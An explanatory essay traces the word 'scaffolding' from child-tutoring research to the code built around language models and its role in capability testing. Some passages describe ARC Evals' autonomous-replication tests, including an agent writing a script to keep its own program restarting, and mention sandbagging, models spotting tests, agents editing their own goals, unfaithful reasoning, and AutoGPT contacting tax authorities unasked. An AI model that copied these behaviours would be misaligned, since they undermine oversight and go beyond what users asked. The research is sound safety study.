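# The term "scaffolding" in AI: where it came from and what it means

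## From tutoring children to prompting language models

In artificial intelligence, "scaffolding" usually means the code and prompts that people build around a language model to extend what it can do. Psychologists and teachers were already using the word for temporary help that lets a learner do a task they couldn't do alone. Writers on AI now use it in both senses, sometimes without saying which. The senses can differ in what happens when the scaffolding is removed. A pupil who has learned long division can still do it without the teacher's help, while a language model may no longer be able to open a file without the code around it.

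A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while people use it, and it has no memory between calls. The input text is called the prompt. In an example from *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a prompt pairs the genre jazz with Louis Armstrong, then names the genre country and leaves the artist blank. The model will probably supply a country singer. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account in one call. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act in a loop towards a goal. The software sends a prompt, carries out the action named in the model's reply, and sends the result back in the next prompt.

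### The 1976 study

The older use goes back to "The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving", which the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross published in 1976. David Ausubel had already written of "ideational scaffolding" in 1963, and Bruner had applied the metaphor to exchanges between parents and infants in 1975, but Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, credits the 1976 paper with the first extended treatment. The paper described a process that lets a child or novice achieve something "which would be beyond his unassisted efforts". The adult handles the parts of the task that the learner cannot yet manage, and the learner concentrates on the rest.

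The task was to build a wooden pyramid of 21 interlocking blocks in six levels. According to *Wood's role of tutors in problem solving study (1976)* (2017), a set of revision notes for psychology students, the researchers advertised to parents within five miles of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and recruited 30 children, ten each aged three, four and five, with equal numbers of boys and girls. The tutor saw each child individually for 20 minutes to an hour. After five minutes of free play, she joined two small blocks while the child watched, or asked the child to join them, and then left as much as she could to the child. When the child needed help, she first gave a general prompt to make more of the same or asked a question that pointed to an error. She put blocks together herself only if that didn't work.

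Older children needed less help, and they made better use of the help they got:

| Measure | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds | Five-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts done without help | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Success rate when the tutor showed | 40% | 63% | 80% |
| Success rate when the tutor told | 18% | 40% | 57% |
| Median number of acts | 39 | 41 | 32 |

*child psychology topic 4*, another student's summary, has the same percentages. It adds that the three-year-olds rejected 11 of the tutor's suggestions, while the older children rejected almost none. The youngest took apart about as much as they built. Yet they could recognise a correct construction about as well as the older children could. Wood, Bruner and Ross concluded from this that a learner has to understand what a solution looks like before producing one, so a demonstration does not help a child who cannot tell that it has worked.

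One tutor worked with all 30 children, and there was no comparison group that built the pyramid without her. The study therefore describes how her help changed with the children's age, but it cannot show how much they learned from it.

Wood, Bruner and Ross sorted the tutor's work into six functions, which Boblett (2012), in *Scaffolding*, glosses one by one. The block task illustrates them:

- Recruitment is getting the child interested. The tutor joins two blocks in front of a child who has been playing with them.
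- Reduction in degrees of freedom is cutting the task down to steps that the child can manage. The tutor picks out the right blocks and leaves the child to fit them together.
- Direction maintenance is keeping the child in pursuit of the goal. The tutor asks a child who has drifted back into play to make another pair like the last one.
- Marking critical features is drawing attention to what matters. The tutor holds a faulty pair next to a correct one and asks whether they look the same.
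- Frustration control is keeping the stress of failure low. The tutor might pass lightly over a mistake.
- Demonstration is showing the solution to a step so that the child can imitate it. The tutor might complete a pair that the child has half assembled.

Later summaries often misidentify the tutor. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, correctly describes a single tutor, who was not a parent of any of the children. Stone attributes the support to the children's parents in one passage and to an expert teacher in another. The mistake is understandable, since Wood had worked on a 1975 study of mothers as teachers and Bruner was studying mothers and infants around the same time.

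Many people also credit the term to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, as the textbook chapter *Supporting Children's Problem Solving* points out. They associate it with his "zone of proximal development", the gap between what a child can do alone and with guidance. Wood, Bruner and Ross did not cite Vygotsky, though Bruner knew his work and had written the introduction to the 1962 English translation of *Thought and Language*. According to Stone, Courtney Cazden made the link explicit in 1979.

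Vygotsky did use the word, although Stone writes that he never did. In *Re: Thank you to Peter*, a message to an academic mailing list, Smagorinsky (2018) shares a passage from a 1930 book by Vygotsky and Alexander Luria. They describe a child learning to walk whose walking is still "in scaffolding", meaning that the child holds on to external objects. Smagorinsky considers this a different concept from Bruner's, because the child uses whatever is there and no adult designs the support.

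### Fading

Teachers call the gradual withdrawal of help "fading". Wood (2021), in *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*, the text of a 2002 keynote, describes an example with two six-year-olds. A boy counts a ten-pence coin as one and concludes he cannot afford an 18-pence eraser. A girl picks up the coin, tells him it is ten, and counts on slowly through the pennies. He then does the count himself while she holds back. The next day the researchers gave him a range of similar tasks to do alone, and he had mastered the idea. Wood thinks holding back is one of the hardest parts of teaching, since a tutor must move from doing to guiding and finally to silence.

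Scholars disagree about whether fading, the gradual withdrawal of help, belonged to the concept from the start. The six functions do not include it, and Boblett says Bruner, Cazden and others added it soon after 1976. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004), Pea, who was a doctoral student in Bruner's Oxford laboratory around 1975, considers it intrinsic. In his view, only the name came later, from a 1989 paper by Collins, Brown and Newman. Wood, Bruner and Ross did write in 1976 that they hoped the learner would not only finish the pyramid but might eventually become competent at the task. That supports Pea on the purpose of the help, though it leaves open how and when a tutor should withdraw it.

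In scaffolding, as Pea describes it, a helper judges what the learner can do, adjusts the help to that level and repeats the cycle until the learner can perform alone. Much support is never withdrawn. People could not carry out many modern activities without computers, and for these, Pea writes, "Fading is simply out of the question". With such support, the person and the tool can do the task together, but the person may never become able to do it alone. Pea calls this "distributed intelligence", meaning intelligence that people, tools and situations accomplish together, and would reserve the word "scaffolding" for help that fades.

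This test is hard to apply because it depends on what happens later. A calculator in a classroom could be either scaffolding or distributed intelligence, and nobody can tell which by examining it. Pea expected the boundary to be contentious. Still, the test gives a fairly clear answer for most of the software around language models. The model's weights do not change as the software runs, so the next call needs the same support as the last one. In Pea's terms that is distributed intelligence, although Pea was writing about science software for schools, long before such systems existed.

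Experiments have given mixed support to the idea that help should track the learner's success. In 1978 Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton divided 32 three-year-olds into four groups of eight. With one group, the adult gave more explicit help after a failure and less after a success. Stone reports that these children did best when they later worked alone, but that nobody had measured their skill beforehand. Two later studies, of 29 and 64 children, also supported calibrated help. In 2025 Nienke Smit and colleagues published a preregistered replication of the 1978 experiment with 285 children and, according to Hendrick, found no benefit from the rule. Their result is evidence against one mechanical way of adjusting help. It does not bear on the 1976 observations, which tested no such rule, and Smit still thinks tutors should watch a struggling child closely and judge when to step in.

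### The word reaches language models

Education researchers applied the word to objects as well as people long before anyone prompted a language model. In the 1980s Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter gave young writers note cards printed with sentence openings, as a temporary aid to more advanced writing. Later researchers described features of classroom software as scaffolds, even when the software could not assess what a pupil needed. In 2004 Pea complained that the concept had become so broad that its significance was unclear.

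It is uncertain how the term then passed into AI. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, defines scaffolding as code built around a language model to augment its capabilities, and calls the origin of this use "unclear". It names the March 2022 paper *PromptChainer* as one early use with language models.

*PromptChainer* (2022) is an unlikely precursor to that definition. It is about "chaining", in which the output of one call to a language model becomes the input to another. The same research group had proposed the technique in *AI Chains* (2021) and found that it helped people complete more complex tasks with more control over the result. One chain in *PromptChainer* runs a music chatbot. The first call checks whether the user's message is about music, and later calls identify what the user wants and list artists. Ordinary code splits the numbered list into separate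 names, and another step sends a query to YouTube.

All of that is scaffolding by the AISafety.info definition, but Wu and colleagues call it a chain. They use the word "scaffolds" for help that their visual editor gives the person using it. The editor offers "scaffolds for building a mental model of LLM's capabilities" and also helps the user convert data between steps and trace errors. Three designers and a developer tried the editor, and all four built the chains they had planned, with an average of 5.5 steps.

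The paper used "scaffolding" in connection with language models in early 2022, but in a sense much closer to its meaning in classroom software than to the newer one, code around a model. It therefore doesn't show when the newer sense began. That sense was in print by 2023, when the researcher Beren Millidge defined it. Some engineers now prefer "harness" for much the same thing. It is still unknown who first used "scaffolding" to mean code around a model.

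### Three possible sources

Some of the parallels between tutoring and prompting are close, which makes tutoring the most tempting candidate for the source of the AI term. Splitting a task into a chain of small calls resembles reduction in degrees of freedom, and putting worked examples into a prompt resembles demonstration. But a programmer can arrive at both without having heard of Bruner, since dividing a problem into parts is ordinary engineering. The parallel also covers only part of the tutor's job, because software around a model has little use for recruitment or frustration control.

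AISafety.info explains the term as a metaphor from construction, with structures built up around a language model, but cites no early user who had that image in mind. Stone observes that builders need the same scaffolding each time they put up a similar building, whereas a child needs less and less help with the same task. A language model with fixed weights is more like the building site in this respect, because it doesn't learn from the help it gets. The comparison with construction fits less well in another respect, since builders take the scaffolding down and engineers usually ship theirs with the product.

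In web development, "scaffolding" also means starter code that a tool generates automatically. The best-known example is Ruby on Rails, a framework from the mid-2000s, which has a command that writes the basic pages for creating, viewing, editing and deleting records. Developers then replace or extend the generated code. This use would have made the word familiar to many of the people who later wrote software for language models, but Rails scaffolding is a first draft of the application itself rather than a support for something inside it.

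There is no evidence that the AI term came from any of these three sources. *PromptChainer* has no stated link to the later use, the building explanation doesn't include a history of how the word was adopted, and the only support for the Rails connection is a shared word and an audience that plausibly knew Rails. The building explanation requires the fewest assumptions, because any English speaker could have made the comparison. In that case, psychologists and engineers both took the word from building, possibly independently.

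### Where the tutoring sense survives in AI

The older meaning is still in use when a language model acts as the tutor. A program that gives a student a hint, waits for an attempt and then gives a smaller hint is scaffolding in the 1976 sense, with the model in place of the adult. By Pea's test, the help has scaffolded learning if the student can later solve such problems without the program, but if the student still needs it, the student and the program are sharing the work.

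It also survives in training, where the model is the learner. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model makes little progress if it almost never produces a good attempt. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) addresses this problem with "rubric-scaffolded" reinforcement learning. The researchers add checklists of what a good answer should contain to the task instructions, so that the model produces better attempts to learn from. They then reduce this guidance as training proceeds, aiming for the model to answer well without it.

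This method withdraws its hints, so it resembles the tutor with the blocks much more closely than the software usually called scaffolding does. Because training changes a model's weights, the model can come to need less help than it did at the start.

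## The program around the model, and the comparison with a mind

Unlike training, the software that engineers usually call scaffolding works through the prompt. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the fuller early descriptions of such software. ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, tested how close OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were to being able to earn money, obtain computing power and copy themselves without human help. A language model can't run a command by itself, so the researchers first had to turn the models into agents, using code they called a "scaffolding program".

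### One cycle of the loop

One of the report's examples is the harmless task of summarizing a file called info.txt. A cycle goes like this:

1. The scaffolding program sends the model a prompt that states the goal and lists the permitted kinds of action, such as running a command.
2. The model writes a thought. Here it might write that it should read the file first.
3. The model writes an action, for instance the command "cat info.txt", which displays a file's contents.
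4. The scaffolding program finds the command in the model's text and runs it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer set up for the test.
5. The program adds the thought, the command and the output to the end of the prompt, then sends the longer prompt to the model.

The model's command is only text until the program runs it. On the next pass, the prompt includes the contents of info.txt, so the model can write the summary and return it as its answer. The agent can keep track of its work only because the prompt grows with each pass.

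The simplest of the agents is GPT-4-simple. The program prompts the model to reason before it acts and gives it one tool, a command line. It puts short outputs straight into the prompt and saves long ones to a file, which the model can open with another command. When the prompt outgrows the context window, the program drops the oldest actions, so the model no longer has access to them.

A human overseer watched every run and checked actions that might affect the outside world before the program carried them out. Occasionally the overseer made up a realistic result instead of letting the action go ahead. The overseer also stepped in when the researchers' own tools broke, but generally gave no help with the task. A run ended when the agent returned an answer, gave up or got stuck repeating itself.

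Much of the work on the scaffolds was fixing bugs and rewording instructions. GPT-4 once tried to summarize a web address with a command meant for files, so the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying the command didn't work on web addresses. The prompt also included an instruction to print a variable if the model needed to see its value.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from three models and three scaffolds:

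| Agent | Model | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | GPT-4, March 2023 release | Reasoning prompt and command line |
| GPT-4-delegate | GPT-4, March 2023 release | The same, plus subagents and a web browser |
| GPT-4-early-delegate | GPT-4, pre-release version | Same as GPT-4-delegate |
| Claude-assistant | Claude v1.3 | Same features as GPT-4-delegate, but with the prompt written as a conversation |

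A subagent is a new run of the loop that starts with a fresh prompt and works on one part of the task.

GPT-4-delegate and GPT-4-early-delegate use the same scaffold with different versions of GPT-4, so the model and the scaffold are separable parts. The release version completed three more of the 12 tasks than the pre-release version. The scaffold can't explain this difference, but the researchers suggest that the extra training OpenAI gave the model before release may. The evidence is weak because each agent attempted each task only once, for a total of 48 runs in the study.

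Another test shows how much an agent depends on its scaffold. The researchers asked Claude-assistant to make sure its scaffolding program would restart within five minutes of stopping. The real program ran outside the virtual machine, so they put a dummy version inside. The agent guessed the wrong location for the program, wrote a restart script for that location, and then tried to stop the program to test the script. If the real program had been there, the agent would have shut itself down.

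All four agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers warned that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", since other people could train the model further, write a better scaffold or give it better tools. This is one reason testers put so much work into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

### How the word spread in spring 2023

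ARC Evals aimed to match the performance of agents that were already public. The best known was AutoGPT, which the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. A user typed in a goal, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly to divide it into tasks, put them in order and carry them out with tools such as a web browser. A venture capitalist made a similar program, BabyAGI, in about three days, with GPT-4 writing the code. By mid-April Silicon Valley was "abuzz", as Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*

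AutoGPT became the top project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but it had accomplished very little. In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) first wrote that it had achieved "absolutely nothing", then acknowledged that some users found it handy for market research. It tended to drift off task, get stuck in loops and leave work half finished.

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Seth Herd (2023) called these programs "agentized" large language models (LLMs). Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Herd acknowledges in the first footnote that "agentized" is a new word and that it relies on a loose definition of agency as flexibly pursuing goals.

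On 11 April, Beren Millidge (2023) proposed the broader term "scaffolded" in *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*. A scaffolded system wraps a program around a language model and chains together several calls to do something too large for a single prompt. Millidge wrote in a footnote that he avoided "agentized" because not all such programs are agents. One of his examples is a program that summarizes a book in stages. It chains calls together, like the music chatbot in Wu and colleagues' *PromptChainer*, but it doesn't choose actions in pursuit of a goal.

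The new word caught on quickly among these writers. A longer post by Herd, published on 18 April, begins its summary with the word "Scaffolded" and recommends Millidge's article in a footnote. Herd probably got the word from Millidge, though the footnote doesn't credit Millidge with coining it. Mowshowitz also wrote that some tasks might "only require the right scaffolding", but didn't explain the word. He may have expected readers to know it, or just to understand the comparison with a building.

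In June, Stephen Fowler adopted Millidge's definition and extended it to systems that combine several language models. He also counted code that only adds "Let's think step by step" to the end of a question. The phrase prompts a model to write out its reasoning, which often improves the answer. But this takes only one call, so it doesn't fit Millidge's description of a chain. If one added sentence is enough, almost every product built on a language model has a scaffold, and readers can infer little about what a product can do from the fact that it has one.

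### The comparison with a computer

Millidge argued that people who built scaffolds had reinvented the general-purpose computer, with text in place of bits. He matched the parts as follows:

| Computer | Scaffolded language model |
|---|---|
| Processor | The language model |
| Working memory (RAM) | The prompt, up to the limit of the context window |
| Disk | An external store of text, usually searchable by similarity of meaning |
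| Memory controller | The rules for deciding which stored text to fetch |
| Drivers for screens, printers and other devices | Plugins and other tools |
| Program | The scaffolding code |

He estimated that GPT-4 performed roughly one operation a second, counting the production of about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) as one operation. Its context window held about 8,000 tokens, which he compared to the memory of a Commodore 64, a home computer from the early 1980s.

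The comparison of the context window to working memory is questionable. A commenter pointed out that a processor has to load data from RAM before using it, whereas a model works on everything in its prompt directly. That makes the context window more like registers, the tiny stores inside a processor, except that it holds enough for many useful tasks. The commenter suggested that people had taken so long to build elaborate chains because a model was already useful without them. Millidge agreed that the best comparison was unclear, but suggested that the delay came about because GPT-3 had been too unreliable and developers had not had wide access to it for long.

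Millidge thought the comparison was weakest on reliability. A processor gives the same result each time it adds the same two numbers, but a request for a summary has many acceptable answers and some bad ones, and the model's output can vary even with random sampling turned off. Programmers can chain millions of processor operations together because each one is almost certain to be right. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success and the steps fail independently, the whole chain succeeds only about 36% of the time. The ARC Evals agents showed a similar weakness. They often wrote plausible plans and completed many individual steps, but consistently failed to overcome the difficulties that came up in complex tasks.

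Computer engineers deal with unreliable parts by adding error correction, and Millidge expected scaffolds to need something similar. Fowler was unsure it would work. Theorems in quantum computing show that a large circuit can be reliable if its parts fail rarely enough, but they usually assume that errors occur at random. Language models are likely to make the same mistakes as one another, so a model checking another's work may miss the errors that matter.

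The comparison better describes how people develop these systems. Like hardware, a model is expensive to make and slow to change. A failed training run can waste months, while a programmer can edit a scaffold and try again immediately. In theory, a programmer can move a scaffold to a new model by changing one line of code, but according to Millidge, programmers in practice fill the scaffold with prompts and safeguards that suit one particular model. The sentences that ARC Evals added to correct GPT-4's habits are a small example.

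### The comparison with a mind

Herd's post of 18 April described the same systems in terms of psychology. Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, called them "language model cognitive architectures". A cognitive architecture is a computer model of the mind in which separate parts, such as memory and decision-making, work together. Researchers had been building them for decades. In ACT-R, one of the best known, a central component selects the next mental action. Herd proposed putting a language model in that position and credited the general approach and the term to a 2021 book by David Shapiro.

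Herd compared a language model on its own to a person with excellent automatic language skills but no goals and no memory of events. The scaffold would supply the goals and the memory.

Psychologists use the term "executive function" for the ways people direct their own thinking, such as setting goals, checking progress and changing approach. When someone uses a chatbot, the person does this by writing a prompt, judging the reply and trying again. AutoGPT handed part of this work to a script, which prompted the model to split the goal into smaller ones and later to judge whether it had achieved them. Herd likened AutoGPT's tendency to get sidetracked to the effects of damage to the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in executive function. Herd suggested that the script bring the long-term goals back into the prompt and, to deal with loops, ask the model whether its recent steps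 seemed repetitive.

AutoGPT saved text from earlier steps, searched it for passages related to the current step, and pasted them into the prompt. Herd compared this to episodic memory, the memory of particular events, in which a present experience can bring back a similar one from the past. Herd also compared the context window to working memory, the information a person holds in mind at one time.

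Herd expected these parts to make each other more useful. For example, if an agent failed to order a hairbrush online, an executive prompt could have it identify the difficult step, and it could then use its answer to search for memories of ordering from similar websites. This prediction is the main thing the comparison with a mind adds, since the computer analogy has no equivalent.

The comparison is about what the parts do, and Herd called the systems only "loosely brainlike". A search through text files may serve a similar purpose to human recall, but it works differently. Herd had forecast rapid progress, but wrote in a later comment on the "agentized" post that it had been slower than expected, partly because agents struggled to read web pages and partly because prompting models to reason step by step had worked less well than hoped. Models became much better at such reasoning only with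 special training, as in OpenAI's o1. Herd had expected the scaffold to provide deliberate reasoning, but developers trained much of that ability into the model.

### Reasoning in plain language

Herd thought that scaffolded systems could be easier to align than other advanced AI, "because these systems think in English". People can state an agent's goals, including ethical ones, in ordinary words and read the plans and notes that pass between its steps. This would take little extra effort, since companies were likely to build such agents anyway. In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023), Herd added that a scaffold could send each plan to a fresh copy of the model and ask what might go wrong. The copy would not have seen the discussion that led to the plan, so it would be less likely to repeat the same reasoning.

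The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were also optimistic about what they called language agents, which store their goals in a form people can read. They cited a well-known experiment with a boat-racing game. The designers had rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle round a few of them instead of finishing the race. A capable language agent could instead be told to win the race.

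Fowler agreed that readable text was an advantage, but doubted that people could always take it at face value. Researchers had found odd strings of characters that made some GPT-3 models behave strangely, so a phrase might affect a model in ways that a human reader wouldn't expect. The evidence for this was limited, since newer models did not have those flaws, and Fowler spent a few hours looking for a harmful prompt that a casual reader would overlook and found none.

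His point about the ambiguity of language was better supported. The tax lawyer Dan Neidle said he asked AutoGPT to find advisers who were advertising tax avoidance schemes. The program found some and then tried to report them to the UK tax authority, which Neidle had not asked it to do. Anyone could read the instruction, but it didn't specify how far the agent should go.

Fowler also pointed out that a scaffold's clear layout could make it easier to misuse. If an agent keeps its goals in a labelled text file, its developers can easily inspect them, but the agent could change them just as easily if it had access to its own code. Finding and altering a goal encoded in a network's weights would be much harder for an agent. Fowler acknowledged that this concern was speculative.

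A more direct problem is that the written reasoning may not produce the answer. In the July post Herd acknowledged experiments in which researchers altered a model's intermediate steps and the model still gave the same final answer. The original steps would have misled a reader about how the model reached it. Herd suggested giving each call a smaller piece of the problem, so that less reasoning is hidden within a single call. That might help, but the case for readable reasoning would then depend on how the scaffold divides the work.

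### Whether the model belongs at the centre

A reader of Fowler's post objected to the term "scaffolded LLMs", writing that it was like calling an ordinary computer program a "scaffolded system call". A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file. Programs make many such requests, but nobody names a program after them. The reader thought of a scaffolded system as an ordinary program that uses language models for some of its steps. Fowler replied that he wasn't attached to the term and had chosen it to match existing work.

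The objection is convincing for some systems. In a program that summarizes a book, the code sets the order of the steps and the model fills in the text. "Scaffold" suits GPT-4-simple better, because the model chooses what to do next and the code does little more than run commands and keep a record. Other critics have disliked the word because it suggests a temporary structure.

By July 2023 Herd had come to prefer "language model agent", as more intuitive than "language model cognitive architecture" and more specific than "scaffolded LLM". Herd's term covered only scaffolded systems with an explicit goal, which included AutoGPT but not a system that just prompted a model to reason step by step. The wiki entry *Language model cognitive architecture*, which Herd last edited in September 2024, treats its title, "language model agent" and "scaffold agent" as synonyms. The entry says that "agent"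 better conveys the pursuit of goals and "cognitive architecture" better conveys how much the parts around the model add.

"Scaffold" has remained in use alongside these names. In March 2025 Raemon created a topic page called *AI "Agent" Scaffolds* on the forum LessWrong, and users have since filed the posts by Millidge and Fowler there. *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026) applies the word to the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It also objects to using "language model" to mean only a neural network, arguing that the term originally covered any probabilistic function from text to text. By that definition, a network and its scaffold could together count as one language model.

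## Scaffolding as a way to bring out what a model can do

People who test models for dangerous abilities usually distinguish the network from its scaffold. They want to know what one set of weights can do, and the scaffold is one of the tools they use to find out. This work is called elicitation. Besides improving the scaffold, testers can reword the prompt, allow more attempts or train the model further.

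Elicitation can greatly change a model's score. In a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

### Why a safety test needs a strong scaffold

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't break into a computer network on its own. Testers build an agent on the model and run it on a practice network, where it fails. The model may lack the ability, or the scaffold may have cut off output that the model needed to read. A success would have shown that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that the agent failed with this scaffold. The score is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do, but the developer needs an upper limit. In 2023, ARC Evals gave the same warning about its own results.

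Scaffolds are also easy to replace. As AISafety.info points out, users will try to make a released model more powerful, and some may build better scaffolds than the testers did. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model when that happens. AISafety.info therefore recommends that testers push a model to its limits, because the danger depends on its latent abilities, which prompts alone may not bring out.

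That takes time and inside knowledge. When METR (formerly ARC Evals) judged that further development beyond OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk if trends held, it relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation. Starace reports that, for a study of how long a task AI agents can complete, METR's staff spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the others. They described the published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

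*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines scaffolding more loosely, as "Additional software built to help AI models and systems perform certain tasks", and gives the example of a calculator that improves a system's mathematics. The definition doesn't mention testing, and the glossary has no entry for elicitation, though it has one for "sandbagging", which means performing below one's abilities in a test. A better scaffold is little help when a model does this. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

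### The compute-equivalent gain

If users can improve a model after its release, forecasters need some way to say by how much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked at what they called "post-training enhancements", techniques that people apply after a model's initial training. They sorted them into five classes:

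| Class | What people do | Example | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teach the model to use other software | A web browser for answering questions | More than 13 |
| Prompting | Change the text that goes in | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests |
| Scaffolding | Write a program that structures the reasoning and passes information between copies of the model | An agent that searches through possible solutions | More than 10 |
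| Solution choice | Generate many answers and pick one | A second model that rates 100 answers | More than 26 |
| Data | Improve the material for further training | Detailed explanations written by a larger model | About 10 |

The last column is the compute-equivalent gain. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′ divided by C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

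The scaffolding figure comes from an agent called LATS. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute to train GPT-4, so LATS improved GPT-3.5 by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. LATS explored up to eight levels of possible solutions, with five candidates at each level, and called the model twice for each candidate, once to write it and once to reflect on it. It therefore used up to 80 times the computation of a single answer.

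These figures are historical and were rough even in 2023. OpenAI had not published the training compute of either model. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their scores from other papers, whose writers may have picked tests that suited their techniques. They calculated a gain of about 400 for LATS on another test, but they used a trend line through only two data points and called the result very uncertain.

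Davidson and colleagues' policy argument depends less on the exact numbers. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but many people can afford to write a scaffold. They suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous, to leave room for improvements that nobody has made yet.

Davidson and colleagues classify a calculator as a tool enhancement, though they acknowledge that their classes overlap. Bengio and colleagues use a calculator as their example of scaffolding. A reader who sees that "scaffolding" improved a score therefore needs to know whether the writer counts tools and prompts as scaffolding.

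### Unhobbling

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, called a wider group of improvements "unhobbling". To hobble a horse is to tie its legs so that it can't run away. He compared early language models to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. That person would give better answers if allowed to work on paper, without being any cleverer.

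He defined unhobbling as algorithmic improvements, beyond the training of better base models, that "unleash model capabilities". A base model is one that has only had its initial training. His list has six items:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback is further training based on people's ratings of a model's answers.
- Chain of thought is reasoning written out step by step.
- Scaffolding divides the work between several calls. One makes a plan, for example, while others propose solutions and criticize them.
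- Tools include web browsers and programs for running code.
- Context length is the size of the context window.
- Post-training improvements are later rounds of training that make better use of what the base model learned.

Unhobbling therefore covers more than scaffolding. Human feedback and post-training change the model's weights, and a longer context window usually requires changing the model too. A user who has only the finished model can't make these changes.

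Aschenbrenner's evidence often mixes gains from scaffolding with gains from training. He cites METR's tests of GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks, where the base model scored 5%, the released version 20%, and a later version with better training, tools and scaffolding nearly 40%. Further training accounts for the first increase, but the second has several causes that the figures don't separate. He also writes that "simple scaffolding" lifted GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 on HumanEval. "Simple" is a poor description of the method he links to, LATS, which used about 80 times the computation. Davidson and colleagues also relied on LATS, so the two accounts aren't independent.

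The name "unhobbling" also implies that the model already has the ability, as a hobbled horse can already run. Aschenbrenner wrote of the "incredible latent capabilities" of base models. That description fits chain of thought, since the model writes every step itself, but fits some scaffolds much less well.

### Revealing an ability or adding one

When a language model uses a calculator to multiply two long numbers, the calculator does the multiplication. The model only has to recognise that the problem requires multiplication and enter the right numbers. It would be misleading to say the scaffold brought out the model's latent ability to multiply, because the scaffold added an ability the model didn't have.

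Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with their measure because some of the scaffolded systems they reviewed did things that a bare language model can't do at all, such as playing Minecraft. In one experiment, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. A larger network that only produces text still couldn't carry out the synthesis, so there is no C′ to put into the formula. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no gain for many of the scaffolds.

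Other cases fall in between. AISafety.info describes FunSearch, a scaffold that found new solutions to the cap set problem, a well-known question in combinatorics. The language model wrote candidate programs, and ordinary code ran and scored them, then returned the best ones to the model as a starting point. The ideas came from the model, but it could not have reliably picked out the good ones on its own.

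Whether a scaffold reveals an ability or adds one matters little for a safety test, since a malicious user benefits either way. The distinction matters more to a company deciding what to protect. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues argue that a stolen scaffold that works with many models could improve all of them. If it suits only one model, a thief would also need that model's weights. Anthropic accidentally leaked the scaffold of its coding product Claude Code in March 2026.

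"Bringing out" also poorly describes what scaffolds do to a model's behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scaffolding made some models less sycophantic and others more so, and the direction was hard to predict. The study did not test dangerous abilities, which may or may not vary in the same way.

### Large differences in cost, smaller ones in success

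By 2026 researchers were comparing scaffolds by holding the model fixed and changing the software around it. Many of them call that software a "harness", though people disagree about exactly how that term relates to "scaffold".

For *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses. They drew 50 tasks at random from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work such as fixing bugs, sampling from eight categories in proportion to their size. They ran each of the six combinations of model and harness once on every task, with nearly the same instructions and a 15-minute limit.

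| Harness | Tasks solved, Qwen | Tasks solved, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Each model's success rates differ by at most 8 percentage points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Both took a similar number of turns, so the difference comes from the tokens counted in each turn. OpenCode also averaged about two turns per task in which the agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for Goose.

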